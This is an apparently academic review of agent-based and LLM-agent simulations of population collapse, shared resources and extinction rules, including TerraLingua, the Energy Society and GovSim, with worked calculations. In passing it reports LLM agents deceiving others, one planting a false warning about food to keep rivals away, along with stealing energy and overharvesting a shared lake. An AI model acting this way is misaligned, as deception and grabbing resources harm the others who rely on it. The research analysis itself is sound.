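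I trust the model's one clear failure more than its fit. After 1300 the simulated valley could still feed a reduced population, but the real valley emptied. Axtell and colleagues suggest that social factors drew or drove the last people away, or that too few remained to keep their cultural institutions going. They also mention epidemics. CoMSES Net's successor model, *Artificial Long House Valley*, adds individuals of different ages and sexes. This makes the population dynamics more realistic but doesn't by itself settle why everyone left.

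Anyone who builds a simulated society can run Janssen's comparison. If the number of agents the food could support already predicts the population curve, the simulation's close match to that curve is weak evidence about the agents' decisions.

### Refuges and recolonisation

In Long House Valley, a household that failed didn't ruin its neighbour's field. Zandee, Waring and Ringsmuth (2026) tested how much it matters whether agents draw on separate stocks or a common one in *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism*. Their world has 41 by 41 patches and starts with 500 agents. Restrained agents never harvest more than the maximum sustainable yield, while unrestrained agents take as much as they physically can. Agents also inherit rules about whom to attack, whom to share with and whether to check how their partners harvest. At each step, an agent with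 a heavier neighbour has a 10% chance of copying that neighbour's traits.

In the local condition, each patch had its own stock, which regrew logistically, and 98% of runs lasted to step 1,000. In the global condition, all agents harvested one stock with the same total capacity, and every population collapsed, at step 123 on average.

The local populations overharvested. Their total mass peaked around step 25 and had fallen to an average of 40% of that peak by step 100. Unrestrained agents had stripped their surroundings and died, while some restrained groups had kept and defended their stocks. Food then spread slowly from the surviving patches into the empty ones, and the restrained agents followed it.

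An empty patch can't regrow logistically by itself, but it can recover because food spreads from neighbouring patches, which a global stock doesn't have. In this model, each patch divides 1% of its stock among its eight neighbours at every step. An empty patch surrounded by full ones therefore receives 1 kg in the first step and, if nobody harvests it, reaches half its capacity of 100 kg in about nine steps.

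A simplified example shows how much separate regions can protect a population. Suppose a world has four regions, agents strip each one with probability 0.2 per period, and a stripped region recovers by the next period if any other region still has food. If the regions are stripped independently, all four are stripped in the same period with probability 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, which would take 625 periods on average, compared with five for a world with one region.

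Local depletion also changes which agents survive. Zandee and colleagues split the selection for restraint, S, into two parts:

S = Cov(w_g, z_g) + the average over groups of Cov(w_ig, z_ig).

Here z is 1 for a restrained agent and 0 for an unrestrained one, and w is the agent's number of descendants relative to the population average. An agent's descendants include any copies of it and, if it survives, the agent itself. The subscript g marks group averages, and ig marks individuals within a group. The first term is positive if groups with more restraint have more descendants per agent, and the second is positive if restrained agents have more descendants than others in their own group.

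For example, a population might have two groups of ten. The first has eight restrained members, who leave 1.2 descendants each, and two unrestrained ones, who leave 1.5. The second has two restrained members, who leave 0.5 each, and eight unrestrained ones, who leave 0.8. Unrestrained members leave more descendants in both groups, so the individual term is −0.048. But the first group leaves so many more descendants overall that the group term is +0.078, and restraint rises from 50% of the population to 53%.

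With local stocks, the group term was positive in 96% of intervals in the first half of the run, and the individual term in only 12%. With a global stock, both terms were mostly negative. In that case, a group that took less food left more for everyone else.

However, the comparison changes two things at once, because local stocks both create refuges and let agents exclude others. A world with separate stocks but no way to exclude greedy neighbours might do much worse than 98%.

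Greedy depletion also appeared in an earlier evolutionary simulation. In *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments*, Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023) gave each agent a small neural network that changed only through random mutation at birth. They never reset the world, and food grew back mainly next to other food. Three of five runs collapsed after several generations. In a run that survived, the early population also depleted most of the map, but a little food kept sprouting at random, which eased the shortage.

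Their settings imply that new food has a 0.00005 chance of appearing in each cell at each step, or about four items per step across the grid of 80,000 cells. Each item covers an agent's energy use for 40 steps, so this supply could support about 160 agents at a steady energy level if they found all of it. Some agents later evolved to wait beside patches of food and let them spread. They lived alongside others that travelled widely and ate whatever they came across.

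### World size and a compass

In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) scaled up this kind of experiment to more than 60,000 agents. Their agents need water, energy and biomass. The total biomass never changes, and when an agent dies, its biomass stays where it died. The agents' networks have no memory and change only when parents pass mutated copies to their offspring.

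In a world with sea on one side and a beach on the other, agents in the water sometimes wander ashore, can't find their way back, and die. Each death moves biomass from the sea to the land, so the sea supports fewer agents. In one typical run, the population had nearly died out by step 125,000, and the last agent died around step 185,000, although the beach was rich in biomass.

A compass sensor, which indicates the direction an agent is facing, can let a population escape the trap. Some populations with compasses evolved to walk inland, eat the biomass left by the dead and return to the water, which Bejjani and colleagues call "mining". The table gives results for the beach world, and each of its cells covers four runs of up to two million steps.

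| Grid size | Starting agents | Extinct with compass | Extinct without compass | Steps to extinction without compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1024 × 1024 | 32,768 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | – |
| 512 × 512 | 8,192 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 280,000 to 1,085,000 |
| 256 × 256 | 2,048 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 110,000 to 185,000 |
| 128 × 128 | 512 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 55,000 to 90,000 |
| 64 × 64 | 128 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | at most 45,000 |

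The team then ran 192 simulations at two sizes, 128 × 128 and 512 × 512, and compared their hazards. The hazard is the rate at which populations that are still alive die out. In the Cox model that they fitted, it has the form

h(t) = h₀(t) · a^L · b^C,

where L is 1 in the larger world and 0 in the smaller, and C is 1 with a compass and 0 without. The baseline h₀(t) can rise or fall over time in any way. The hazard ratios a and b are the factors by which size and the compass multiply it. Bejjani and colleagues estimated a at 0.04 (with a 95% confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.07) and b at 0.03 (0.01 to 0.05). They treated runs that reached two million steps as censored, since those populations might have died later.

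In this model, a hazard ratio of 0.04 means that the share of large-world populations still alive at any time equals the small-world share raised to the power 0.04. If only 1% of the small-world populations have survived, about 83% of the large-world ones have (0.01^0.04 ≈ 0.83). The ratio doesn't mean that 4% of the larger populations died, or that they lived 25 times as long.

The model also assumes that size has the same proportional effect at all times, with or without a compass. The beach table suggests that the effect differs between the two conditions. In the 512 × 512 world, all four populations without a compass died, though later than in smaller worlds, while none of those with a compass did. Lasting survival at that size therefore seems to have required a way back to the water.

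A larger grid has more cells, more food and more agents. Bejjani and colleagues separated the effects of some of these factors in the 256 × 256 world, using agents with compasses. Starting with 128 agents or with 8,192 made no clear difference to extinction, because all the populations approached a similar size within 50,000 steps. Extinctions became rarer when the share of cells that started with biomass rose from a sixteenth to a half, and the average peak population of surviving runs rose from 1,608 to 5,353. This fits the capped birth–death model, in which a higher cap greatly lengthens the time to extinction.

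Another experiment tested whether one large world was just the average of many small ones. It compared 4 worlds of 512 × 512, 16 of 256 × 256 and 64 of 128 × 128. Each set had the same total area and the same total number of starting agents. None of the four large populations with compasses died out, but many of the 64 small ones did. Small worlds in separate simulations can't recolonise each other, and a useful mutation in one never reaches the others.

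Bejjani and colleagues give two reasons why size helps populations survive. A large population is less likely to fluctuate down to zero, and it produces more mutations, which give it more chances to discover mining. The second reason has direct support, since populations in the larger world discovered mining at about six times the rate. Part of the apparent effect of size therefore comes from better behaviour.

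### A collapse set by the calendar

Agents can also die out while food is plentiful. In the ethologist John Calhoun's "Universe 25" experiment, eight mice with ample food and shelter multiplied to about 2,200 in 560 days, well below the enclosure's capacity of 3,840. Births then stopped and the colony died out. Mantzaris (2025), in *Hierarchy Entropy Degeneration Explains the Rat Utopia Population Collapse* (the "rats" are Calhoun's mice), proposes that the enclosure let every animal see the social hierarchy, and that once the animals were certain of their rank, they had no reason to compete, mate or care for young.

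The model describes uncertainty about rank with a number u, from 1 (no idea) to 0 (complete certainty). The mice play a game in which they either engage with each other or withdraw, and the payoffs depend on u. Solving the game gives the share that engages, x. All mice engage if u is at least 0.8, none do if it is 0.4 or less, and the share in between is 2.5u − 1. The population N then changes from month t to the next by

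N(t+1) = s(t)N(t) + r(t)x(t)²N(t),

where s is the survival rate and r is a birth factor.

Mantzaris sets u, s and r as functions of time. Uncertainty stays at 1 until month 10.5, falls to 0.75 by month 18.5 and then drops towards 0. Births end around month 21, when uncertainty falls below 0.4. During the decline, the birth factor shrinks to zero and monthly survival falls from 93% to 57%. The schedule for these changes takes month 52, the date of extinction, as an input. The model includes a penalty for overcrowding, but it never takes effect. A colony that started with four mice would therefore stop breeding in the same month as one that started with eight, but at half the size.

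Two changes to the equations separate the social explanation from the schedule. If the mice never lose interest in each other, so that x stays at 1, the colony still dies, because after month 52 there are no births and 43% of the animals die each month. If monthly survival instead stays at its base rate of 95% but x falls as Mantzaris assumes, births still end around month 21, and the population takes about 150 months to fall from 2,200 mice to one.

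The game explains why births would stop if certainty about rank rose as assumed, but not why certainty rose. The speed of the final collapse comes from the survival schedule. The population equations don't represent the enclosure or what the mice could see, although that is the proposed cause. The agent-based version in the appendix also takes its uncertainty from a schedule. A real test would let the mice learn their ranks from simulated encounters, vary how much they can see, and check whether some colonies survive. The match with Universe 25 can't replace that test, because Mantzaris took the dates of the plateau, the decline and the extinction from that colony.

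### What depends on how the agents decide

Some of these results follow from the world's rules and should apply to any agents, including LLM agents. More food supports a larger population, and a patch that agents have stripped can refill only from its neighbours. But separate stocks protect a population only if its members don't strip them all at once.

Whether that condition holds depends on the agents. Agents that all run on the same language model might overharvest everywhere at once. If this happens in 2% of periods in the four-region example, the average wait for total loss falls from 625 periods to about 46.

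Results about which behaviour wins carry over less well to LLM agents. The agents in Zandee and colleagues' model have no memory or foresight and notice a shrinking global stock only through hunger. An LLM agent can read that the stock is falling, though it may still harvest too much. Zandee and colleagues don't conclude that global resources must collapse, and they cite the protection of the ozone layer as a case where people acted together in time.

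The same applies to the time evolution needs to discover a solution. In the 256 × 256 beach world, all four populations whose networks had a single small layer died out, while in the 512 × 512 world such populations consistently discovered mining. The larger population could try more mutations. Populations also died out when mutation rates were very low, because behaviour hardly changed, or very high, because offspring lost what worked. An LLM agent might work out how to get back to the sea within its own lifetime, which would make a small world less dangerous than these runs suggest.

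Agents that decide well still need information they can use. A compass helped most in worlds where walking in one fixed direction always led to water. In 512 × 512 worlds, no population with compasses died out on an island or an isthmus. Two of four died out around a lake and one of four beside a channel, where no single direction always leads to water.

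## Writing the rules of death, birth and rescue

In the beach world, dead agents stayed dead and new agents came only from living ones. Bejjani and colleagues chose both rules before the first run, which made extinction an absorbing state. Anyone who builds a simulated society must decide whether dead agents can return, where new agents come from, whether a resource can regrow from nothing, what agents can store, and what remains of their knowledge after they die. The table compares four worlds of LLM agents on these points. An "artifact" is a text an agent leaves in the world for others to read.

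| Rule | *TerraLingua* | Energy Society (Hansen and colleagues) | Fishery (Rehm) | Emergence World (Akkil and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What stops an agent | Zero energy, or age 100 | Zero energy | Too little food and no savings, or removal by law | Zero energy, or a vote |
| Way back | None | A donation from an active agent | None after starvation | None |
| New agents | Any agent can pay for a child | None | None | By vote |
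| Supply of the resource | The world keeps adding food | New jobs every round | The remaining stock doubles, so zero stays zero | Regular grants of credits |
| Reserves | Energy | Energy | Personal accounts and a treasury | Energy and credits |
| What outlasts an agent | Artifacts | Only recent entries in others' memories | Laws | Blogs, archive, billboard, constitution |
| Permanent end | Last agent dies | Last agent switches off | Lake is empty, or nobody is left | Last agent dies |

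The last row follows from the rules alone (the transition function T). The agents' policy π can make other states permanent in practice, as happened in both *TerraLingua* and the Energy Society.

### One lifetime without children

*TerraLingua* starts with 20 agents on a grid of 50 by 50 cells. Each begins with 50 energy, loses 1 per step whatever it does, and gains energy by stepping onto food. Having a child takes 50 energy from its single parent, which can give the child more. In the paper's sample prompt, each food item provides 10 energy. A founder that lives its full 100 steps and has one child therefore uses 150 energy and has to find about ten food items.

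The researchers ran each condition with five random seeds for at most 3,000 steps, or 30 lifespans. The paper gives these mean durations:

| Condition | Difference from the core version | Mean duration in steps | In lifespans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreadable artifacts | Agents can write artifacts but not read or use them | 2,251 | 22.5 |
| Core | – | 1,671 | 16.7 |
| No motivation | No closing paragraph telling agents to choose their own goals | 1,590 | 15.9 |
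| Long memory | Agents see the last 20 steps instead of the last one | 755 | 7.6 |
| Abundance | The same long memory, with plentiful and evenly spread food | 419 | 4.2 |
| Creative prompt | Closing paragraph urges agents to create and innovate | 108 | 1.1 |

Runs still going at step 3,000 are censored, so a mean that includes them understates how long those populations would have lasted.

The creative prompt produced the most artifacts per agent, 9.6 on average, and the shortest-lived populations. A second language model that labelled the logs recorded only 0.018 births per agent, while a population needs an average of one per agent to keep its size. The populations lasted a mean of 108 steps, little longer than one lifespan. Every founder is dead by step 100, so at least one of the five runs must have had a birth.

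The labels probably miss some events, because the same labelling model recorded only 4.2 artifact creations per agent, less than half the actual number. Even if it missed births at the same rate, the true figure would be about 0.04 births per agent, still far too low.

The last survivors died of old age, not hunger. An agent that never eats or receives energy dies at step 50, so these agents, who lived longer, must have got energy from somewhere. In the core runs, the same model could keep a population going for many generations in the same world. The creative prompt changed only the policy π, not T, and the new policy hardly ever chose the one action that could prevent extinction.

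An experiment that stopped at step 90 might have presented this population as busy and productive. The length of a run matters as much as the rule about births, because agents that neglect reproduction look fine until the founders reach the age limit. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), a simulation of moral evolution, uses a much shorter lifespan. Its eight founders start at age 10, no agent lives past 20, and a run lasts up to 80 steps. If agents age by one per step and children start at zero, the population needs at least four more generations to reach step 80. Without an age limit, agents that never reproduce can survive as long as they find food.

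Small differences in births can produce large differences in how long a population lasts. With 20 founders and an average of 0.5 children per agent, the expected size of a generation falls below one after five generations. With 0.9 children, it takes 29. The durations in the table therefore don't measure how much worse the agents behaved in one condition than in another. The number of children per completed life is easier to interpret, and a researcher can estimate it long before the population dies out.

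### Did a longer memory overload the agents?

*TerraLingua* attributes the short lives under long memory and abundance to cognitive load, meaning the agents had too much text to process and made less stable decisions. It also suggests that populations with unreadable artifacts lasted longest because they had less to read.

The core and long-memory conditions differ only in the length of the history, and the mean duration fell by more than half with long memory. Chance may account for part of this drop, since each condition had only five runs. More importantly, a longer history changes what information an agent has as well as how much it reads. For example, agents with long memories gave energy away more often, which could have left some donors short of the 50 energy they needed for a child. The paper charts births and foraging per agent in every condition, but it infers the overload from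 the shorter durations rather than from those counts. The evidence that longer memory shortened the runs is therefore stronger than the evidence that overload was the reason.

The condition without personality traits doesn't fit the explanation well, because its prompt is shorter than the core version's, yet the paper doesn't list it among the long-lived conditions. But removing the traits also removes a "fertility" score, which specifies how strongly each agent wants to reproduce, so agents without it may have had fewer children.

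The abundance condition differed from the core version in both memory and food, so the fair comparison for extra food is with the long-memory condition. Mean duration was 1,671 steps in the core version, 755 with long memory and 419 with abundance. About three-quarters of the drop from the core version to abundance therefore appears when memory alone changes. The remaining gap of 337 steps is compatible with a harmful effect of extra food, but five runs per condition are too few to establish one.

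If abundance did harm the agents, cognitive load could still be the reason, because agents receive a list of visible food, which is longer in a richer world. *TerraLingua* also reports more aggression and territorial behaviour under abundance, with some agents repeatedly stealing energy from others who entered their area. But aggression can't fully explain any harm, because it was even more common among individual agents in the longest-lasting condition, the one with unreadable artifacts.

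Two experiments would separate these explanations. One would combine abundant food with a one-step memory, the combination missing from the table. The other would keep the one-step memory but pad the prompt with 20 steps' worth of irrelevant text. If padding shortened the populations' lives as much as real history did, load would be the likely cause. All the agents ran on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model released in 2025, and stronger models may cope better with a longer history.

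### Death that another agent can reverse

In the Energy Society, where a donation can restart an agent that has run out of energy, each call to an agent's language model costs

C = k · T · S^α.

Here T is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model generates, including its reasoning, and S is its size in billions of parameters. Hansen and colleagues set k to 0.015 and α to 0.5, so generating 1,000 tokens uses 30 energy for a model of size 4 and 45 for one of size 9. Three of the five agents used models of size 4, and the other two used models of sizes 8 and 9.

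In each round, the agents first recommend actions to one another. Each then chooses to answer one of 12 exam questions, donate or idle. A correct answer earns 200, 500 or 800 energy depending on difficulty, and agents that solve the same question share the reward.

When agents were prompted to maximise their own energy, none donated. The two larger agents switched off in every run, after an average of 14.0 and 5.2 active rounds. They stayed off because no other agent rescued them, although the rules allowed it.

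When the goal was the group's total energy, the two larger agents received 59 donations over the five runs. These gave the pair 10.4 extra active rounds per run, or slightly less than one round per donation. The donations left the smaller agents, 1 and 3, with a combined 7.4 fewer active rounds per run. Agent 1 used 29% of its actions to donate and switched off in two of the five runs, and agent 3 switched off in one. Neither had switched off under the selfish instruction.

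The donors had been told to maximise total energy, but most of these rescues probably reduced it. A rescue adds to the group's energy only if the revived agent then earns more than it spends, and the largest agent earned only 0.36 energy for each unit it spent. If it receives 250 energy and keeps earning at that rate, it can spend about 390 before it switches off again. That lasts roughly a round and a half at its usual rate of spending, after which the group has lost the whole gift.

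Donating also takes up a turn. Agent 1 attempted about 16 questions per cooperative run, compared with 30 when it played for itself. Multiplying the reported averages suggests that the group earned roughly 14,000 energy per cooperative run and 18,000 per competitive run. Hansen and colleagues describe the donors as willing to take on risk for the shared objective. The figures fit that description but also suggest that the donors misjudged which rescues served the objective.

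### What changed survival in the Energy Society

Hansen and colleagues then varied one feature at a time. The table shows active rounds summed over the five agents, out of a possible 150. The last two columns count agents that switched off at least once.

| Variant | Active rounds, own energy | Active rounds, group's energy | Agents switched off, own energy | Agents switched off, group's energy |
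|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 109 | 112 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Six questions per round instead of 12 | 106 | 108 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| No discussion | 133 | 143 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| No memory | 117 | 116 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Same price for every model (α = 0) | 150 | 150 | 0 | 0 |

Without discussion, agents chose the same question more often. These collisions rose from 12.8 to 21.0 per run under the selfish instruction and from 8.6 to 21.4 under the cooperative one. Survival still improved because, at these prices, the agents saved more by not paying for recommendations than they lost through the extra collisions.

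Without memory, the agents chose hard questions 57% of the time instead of 38% when they played for themselves, and 58% instead of 36% when they played for the group. This made individual outcomes more erratic. Agent 1 failed in one competitive run, for instance, while agent 4 survived to the end of one. The average number of active rounds rose slightly, but results varied too much between runs to conclude that removing memory helped.

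Halving the number of questions had little effect, which Hansen and colleagues take as a sign that scarcity does not cause collapse. However, there were still six questions for five agents, so each could have had one to itself. Three questions would have tested scarcity more severely.

In the equal-price variant, setting α to zero gives all models the same price per token, but it also halves the price for the small models and cuts it to a third for the largest. To test the effect of equal prices alone, the researchers would have had to raise k at the same time.

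In this variant, under the selfish instruction, the largest agent spent 451 energy per round at the higher rate per token and 153 at the lower, or about 10,000 tokens in both cases. Agent 1 generated a little over 4,000 tokens per round at either rate. The prompt included the energy deducted per token, yet the agents wrote about as much when their token use affected their survival as when it didn't. A designer therefore can't assume that deducting energy for thinking will make agents think more briefly.

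### When no rescuer is left

Once all five agents are off, none can donate, so total shutdown is still irreversible. In four of the five variants, agent 2 stayed active for all 30 rounds of every run, so there was always a possible donor.

The exception is the cooperative condition without memory, in which each agent switched off in at least one run. The averages imply that agent 2 missed 15 rounds in one run and that agent 3 missed 12 in one run. These figures fit either a total shutdown around round 18 or separate failures in different runs, and only the records of individual runs could establish which occurred.

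A two-agent example shows how much rescue can help. Suppose each active agent switches off with probability 0.1 per round, independently of the other. If only one is active and it stays active, it revives its partner in that round. Let m₂ be the mean number of rounds until both are off when both start active, and m₁ the mean when one does. Then

m₂ = 1 + 0.81m₂ + 0.18m₁

m₁ = 1 + 0.9m₂.

The solution is m₂ ≈ 42, compared with about 15 if the agents never revive each other. Total shutdown is still certain in the long run, because both agents can fail in the same round.

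Suppose that each agent still fails with probability 0.1, but half of its failures happen at the same time as the other agent's, perhaps because they share a model and make the same mistake. The pair then lasts a mean of only 18 rounds with rescue and 13 without. Rescue requires one agent to be well when another is not, so a population of identical agents may benefit much less from a donation rule than a mixed one.

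### Adding agents from outside

An operator can remove the absorbing state by adding new agents after a population dies out. Suppose that in the earlier three-state example, with its original probabilities, the operator has a 20% chance at each step of replacing a dead population with a healthy one. In the long run, the world is then healthy 73% of the time, depleted 18% and empty 9%. Because extinction is no longer permanent, the share of time the world is empty is a more useful measure than the time to extinction.

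The result is different if the agents themselves have to arrange the replacement. In *TerraLingua*, a child needs a living parent. In Emergence World, Akkil and colleagues require a vote with 70% approval to add an agent, and this never produced one in the reported runs. Both rules allow a shrinking population to recover, but not an extinct one.

The energy needed for a birth also determines how early a decline becomes irreversible. In *TerraLingua*, a birth uses as much energy as 50 steps of staying alive. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, it uses as much as 150 steps of standing still or 75 of moving. A few hungry survivors may be willing to reproduce but never gather that much. The decline then becomes irreversible while some agents are still alive, so it can't be detected from a headcount alone.

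### Resources that can or cannot regrow from zero

In Rehm's fishery, whatever remains after the catch doubles before the next round, up to the lake's capacity. A single remaining unit grows back to 100 in seven rounds if nobody fishes, but an empty lake never recovers. Some worlds apply such a rule locally. In the apple-picking world of *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025), a tree disappears permanently once its last apple is gone.

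A small outside supply removes this absorbing state. If one fish per period swims into the empty lake from the earlier logistic example (capacity 100, growth rate 0.4), the stock reaches about half of capacity after ten periods without fishing. But if the fleet catches each fish as it arrives, its policy keeps the lake empty forever, even though the rules allow a recovery. An observer who sees only the fish stock cannot distinguish this lake from one that nothing can refill.

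In the Energy Society, new questions appear every round no matter how many the agents answered before. The agents can run out of energy, but they can't use up the questions that supply it, so the world is useful for studying rescue but not overuse.

A stop rule can make a loss look more final than it was. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes GovSim, the fishing benchmark that Rehm extended, in which a run ends after 12 months or as soon as the resource collapses. Rehm also ends a run at collapse. Observers therefore can't see whether the agents could have lived on savings for a while, or whether a late donor or a rule change could have saved some of them. A designer who wants to study recovery should let the run continue until the last agent is gone.

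### Reserves buy time or safety

Reserves let agents survive more bad rounds, but they don't remove an absorbing state. How much they help depends on whether agents earn more than they spend.

Suppose an agent uses one unit per round and gains two with probability 0.55, so its reserve rises or falls by one each round. If it starts with k units, it eventually runs out with probability (0.45/0.55)^k, which is 0.37 for a reserve of 5, 0.13 for 10 and 0.02 for 20. If the chance of gaining is 0.45 instead, the agent is certain to run out, after 10k rounds on average, and a larger reserve only delays this.

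The baseline runs of the Energy Society fit this pattern. Under the selfish instruction, the three small agents earned between 1.13 and 1.42 energy per unit spent and never switched off. The large ones earned 0.55 and 0.38, so a bigger starting reserve would only have postponed their failure.

The same arithmetic applies to shared stores. Five agents in Rehm's fishery need 35 units per round, so a treasury of 100 would feed them for just under three rounds if they stopped fishing. A nearly empty lake takes seven rounds to refill, so they would need 245 units to wait for a full recovery, although they could resume some fishing earlier.

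Reserves also delay deaths. An agent in this fishery draws on its savings before it starves, so the population can stay at five while the fish stock and the agents' savings shrink. A researcher who plots only survivors will see a sudden collapse and miss the long decline that preceded it.

### Knowledge that outlives its author

If knowledge exists only in the memories of living agents, it can die out like a population. Suppose each agent with a skill teaches it at a rate of 1.1 and dies at a rate of 1.0, with no limit on the number of learners. By the earlier formula for founders, the skill disappears with probability 0.91 if one agent has it and 0.39 if ten do. Unless an agent rediscovers it, the loss is permanent even if the population survives. A written record makes the loss reversible as long as some agent can find and understand the text.

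*TerraLingua* lets agents create artifacts that can last forever. Agents used them to build up survival guides and to mark paths that others later followed to food. But populations that couldn't read artifacts lasted an average of 2,251 steps, compared with 1,671 for those that could. Five runs of each kind are too few to prove that reading was harmful, but the experiment offers no evidence that shared records protected a population from extinction.

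Records could do harm in several ways. Each agent has only 100 actions in its life, and writing or editing uses up actions that could have gone to food or children. Records can also be wrong. One agent left a false warning that food was sparse in the south, and its own notes show that it wanted to keep the others away. Even an honest note about food misleads its reader if someone has already eaten the food. It also misleads if someone has carried the note to another cell, because agents give positions relative to where they stand.

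Artifacts can outlast the whole population, so if an operator puts new agents into the same world, they may find instructions, warnings and territorial claims left by the dead agents. This is a good way to study inherited knowledge, but the second population isn't an independent repeat of the first unless the operator clears the old texts.

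## Setting how scarce the shared resource is

The rules about death and regrowth determine which losses are permanent, but how close a population comes to them depends largely on the ratio of what the agents need per round to the most the resource can renew per round. If the ratio is below 1, a healthy resource can meet everyone's needs indefinitely, so a collapse means that the agents took more than they needed or let the stock run too low. If it is above 1, meeting everyone's needs from the resource will eventually exhaust it, and the agents can avoid collapse only by cutting their needs or finding another supply.

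### Collapse without need

Many experiments build on GovSim, the benchmark that Rehm extended. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) used it in *Cooperate or Collapse* to test whether LLM agents can share a renewable resource. Five agents, all running on the same model, fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, and the 12-month run ends early if the stock falls below 5 tons. From a full lake, the group can take 50 tons every month, or 10 tons each. Two other scenarios use the same equations but describe shepherds who share a pasture and factory owners who pollute a river.

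These agents want fish but don't need any to survive, so the ratio of need to renewal is zero and every collapse results from the agents' choices. Collapse also leaves them with less fish. Five agents that empty the lake in the first month get 20 tons each, while five that each take 10 tons a month get 120 tons each over the year.

Self-interested agents do not always empty the lake. *Kant-Q* (2026) describes a version of the fishery for simple learning agents that have no language model and value next month's catch at 90% of this month's. The self-interested ones kept the fishery going for all 12 months and caught 113 tons each on average, although they shared the catch unequally and overfished in 16% of their monthly decisions.

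Most language models of 2024 did far worse. Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each of the three scenarios:

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Mean months survived |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 of 15 | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 of 15 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 6 of 15 | 6.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 3 of 15 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 15 | 3.9 |
| Eight other models | 0 of 15 each | 1.0 to 1.8 |

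In a separate test, each model had to choose a sustainable catch on its own. No model managed this more than about 30% of the time, and scores on the test accounted for 92% of the variation in survival between models. This suggests that many groups failed because they didn't work out the consequences of their catches. The correlation doesn't rule out greed, since stronger models tend to do better on most tests, including ones unrelated to fishing.

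When Piatti and colleagues removed discussion between agents for the four best models, overuse of the resource rose by 22% (their introduction gives 21%). With discussion, the agents usually agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable catch.

The researchers also tried universalization, the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. They added one sentence to each agent's memory, warning that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Mean survival rose by four months, but the sentence also gave the agents a number they would otherwise have had to calculate. Silverio (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, found that the gain seems to come mainly from the number, and that prompts with explicit numbers consistently worked better than abstract ethical ones.

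### What newer models changed

Piatti and colleagues concluded that only the largest models could sustain the resource, but this conclusion was soon outdated. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) ran the fishery simulation three times with each model. GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and the open model DeepSeek-V3 lasted 12 months every time, while nine smaller or older models emptied the lake within about two months. With the universalization sentence, four of those nine also lasted the full year in every run. Silverio later found that a much smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, could sustain the resource. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained for reasoning did better than general models of similar size. Newer models also depended less on explicit limits.

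Some groups fail before they have a chance to talk. Curvo and colleagues point out that the first discussion comes after the first harvest. Each of their GPT-4o-mini agents took 20 tons in the first month, which exhausted the shared resource.

In the same team's reversed version of the problem, five housemates must remove trash before it makes their house unlivable. This scenario is mathematically equivalent to the fishery, but eight of 11 models lasted 12 months in every run, compared with three of the same 11 in the fishery. Changing only the story may therefore affect the survival rate as much as changing the model.

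Agents running on a newer model can still overuse a shared resource when they can't talk. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) ran GovSim without communication on Qwen3.5-35B, with 50 games per scenario. Agents with an ordinary reasoning prompt lasted about three of the 12 rounds on average (26.5%). They lasted longest in the fishery (46.5%) and shortest in the polluted river (11.7%), although the scenarios use the same equations.

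Asking each agent to predict the others' actions and respond to them raised the average only to 32.2%. Yuan and colleagues explain that an agent expecting others to harvest has a reason to harvest first. A different prompt told agents to judge from the situation whether they were competing for the same resource and, if so, to divide it into shares by label. These groups lasted 85.2% of the rounds. The model and the lake were the same, so the plain agents' failures were avoidable even without conversation.

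### A threshold at twice the demand

Suppose the agents in GovSim's lake take a constant total of D tons per round. As long as the stock S is at least D, the next stock is

S′ = 2(S − D),

up to the lake's capacity K. The stock stays level if S = 2(S − D), which gives S = 2D. Subtracting 2D from both sides of the first equation shows what happens at other levels:

S′ − 2D = 2(S − 2D).

The distance from 2D doubles every round. A stock above 2D climbs to the lake's capacity, and a stock below it shrinks to nothing.

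Rehm gave the five agents a need of 7 units each, so D is 35 and the threshold is 70. A stock of 65 then falls to 60, 50, 30 and 0. Its shortfall from 70 starts at 5 and doubles at each step until it reaches 40, when the agents take all 30 remaining fish because they want 35. A stock of 71 grows to 72, 74, 78, 86 and 100.

The doubling makes collapse fast. Even a stock of 69 is gone after seven rounds. Agents that start with a full lake and take 5% more than its maximum sustainable yield empty it in five rounds. The logistic lake described earlier lasted until period 61 under the same excess. Twelve rounds are therefore usually enough to reveal overfishing in GovSim, but would be far too few in a lake that renews more slowly.

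As in the logistic lake, the longer the agents wait to rescue the stock, the more catch they must give up. To return it to 70 in one round, they must give up 5 units of catch if the stock is 65, 10 if it is 60 and 20 if it is 50. If it is 30, even stopping fishing completely raises it only to 60 in one round, so recovery takes two rounds and they give up 45 units in total.

Whether they can do this depends on their savings. With a stock of 65 and 5 units saved, the group can restore the lake without any agent starving. Without savings, one agent starves, but the remaining four need only 28 units and their threshold is 56, so a stock of 65 is safe for them. If the stock has already fallen to 50, the group has to lose two agents before the stock is safe, because the threshold for three agents is 42.

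If 2D is larger than K, even a full lake can't renew fast enough to replace the catch. Rehm tested this by keeping capacity at 100 or letting it fall to 65 or 56, which gives final ratios of need to maximum renewal of 0.70, 1.08 and 1.25. Without self-made laws, groups of newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, reached the end with nobody starving in 52.5% of runs at 0.70, 5.0% at 1.08 and 0% at 1.25. Agents could have prevented every failure at 0.70 by taking only what they needed, but no pattern of fishing could have fed all five to the end at 1.25.

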